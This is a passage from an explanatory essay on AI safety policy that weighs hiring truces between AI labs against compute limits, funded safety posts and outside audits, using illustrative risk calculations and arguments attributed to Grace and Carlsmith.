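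Restraints on speech can make leaving even less useful. In October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned from Google DeepMind in London over its military work, said her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and removed the lifelong part for new hires. Existing contracts still contain it. British law voids any term that would stop a worker from reporting certain dangers, but an employee told The Washington Post that the clause could intimidate people even if no court would enforce it.

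Defenders of a restraint can reply that staff at participating labs could still resign, join a nonprofit or warn the public, as Benton and Coxon did. They would lose the ability to move straight to a more careful lab. A restraint could preserve that option by exempting safety jobs, but labs would then have a reason to call capability jobs safety jobs, and the two kinds of work already overlap.

Whether restraining competition for researchers makes AI safer depends on how likely the lab it protects, the front-runner, is to be careful. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30% without a restraint. With one, it falls to 20% if the front-runner is careful and rises to 35% if it is not. The restraint then reduces the risk only if the front-runner has more than a one in three chance of being careful. If a careless front-runner would raise the chance of disaster to 50%, that threshold becomes two in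 three. These numbers are invented, but anyone who favours a restraint has to make similar assumptions about a particular lab.

Limits on competition for researchers are harder to justify when some labs are not bound by them. When Michigan began to enforce non-compete clauses, some inventors left the state. An American truce would likewise make ByteDance, Tencent and any American lab that refused to sign more attractive to researchers who wanted to move. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes a more general worry, taken from the writer Scott Alexander, that efforts to slow AI may mostly hold back the friendliest and most careful companies, so that reckless ones reach advanced AI first. Grace thinks people give up on slowing AI too easily and lists many ways to do it, most of which have nothing to do with where researchers work.

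### Measures aimed at speed or safety

A shared limit on research or computing power slows every lab it covers, regardless of who works there. If a rule cut compute by 20% at both labs in the two-lab example, each would become about 13% slower. The front-runner's lead would grow from nearly nine months to just over ten, because the follower would need longer to catch up. Moving 50 researchers from one lab to the other changed their combined speed by only 5%, so a hiring restraint is a weak way to slow AI unless a few researchers matter much more than the example assumes.

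Scientists have agreed to limits before. Grace mentions the researchers who halted some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, then drew up guidelines that banned the most worrying ones. Those researchers had far less money at stake than AI labs do.

Carlsmith argues that AI developers may find such a limit easier to keep than people assume. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if only the more careful country rushes, 60% if only the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the more careful country expects the other to rush, it does better to rush, since 50% is lower than 60%. But if it expects the other to wait, it should wait too, since rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Each country then mainly needs assurance about what the other is doing. The same reasoning applies to labs, but a hiring truce would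 give them little assurance, because a lab can keep its promises about recruitment and still train a dangerous model in secret.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about rules within one country than about rules between countries. He would require AI companies to show in detail why a new system is safe, and would ban them from proceeding until a neutral outside body certified that the system met clear standards. Such limits may concentrate power over AI in a few hands, and rivals in other countries may carry on. A total ban on training would also stop some of the safety research the delay is meant to allow.

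Funding safety posts can increase the amount of safety work without a new law, though it doesn't slow anyone down. One hundred posts at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, as much as Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke for his first year. They would enlarge the technical safety field by about a sixth. The new posts would add little if employers filled them from other safety teams, so the money would also have to pay for training newcomers. Safety researchers need chips as well as salaries, as Leike's complaint about OpenAI shows. A tax on very high pay could cover some of the cost, which is a better reason for the tax than any effect on where researchers work.

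Outside audits address carelessness directly, since an auditor with enough access can discover that a front-runner is wasting its lead. They also let worried employees take their concerns to an auditor instead of leaving for a rival. METR, one of the best-known organisations that could do this work, had about 31 people in 2025. Doubling its staff at $1 million per person a year would cost about $31 million annually, less than half the yearly value of the largest pay package WIRED reported.

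Limits on hiring have a clear safety purpose only for auditors, the people who test a lab's models. Testers who hope for a job at the lab might go easy on it. In the United States, an accounting firm may not audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. A similar rule for AI could make testers wait a year before joining a lab they had examined. The wait would make testing a less attractive job, so testers would need higher pay.
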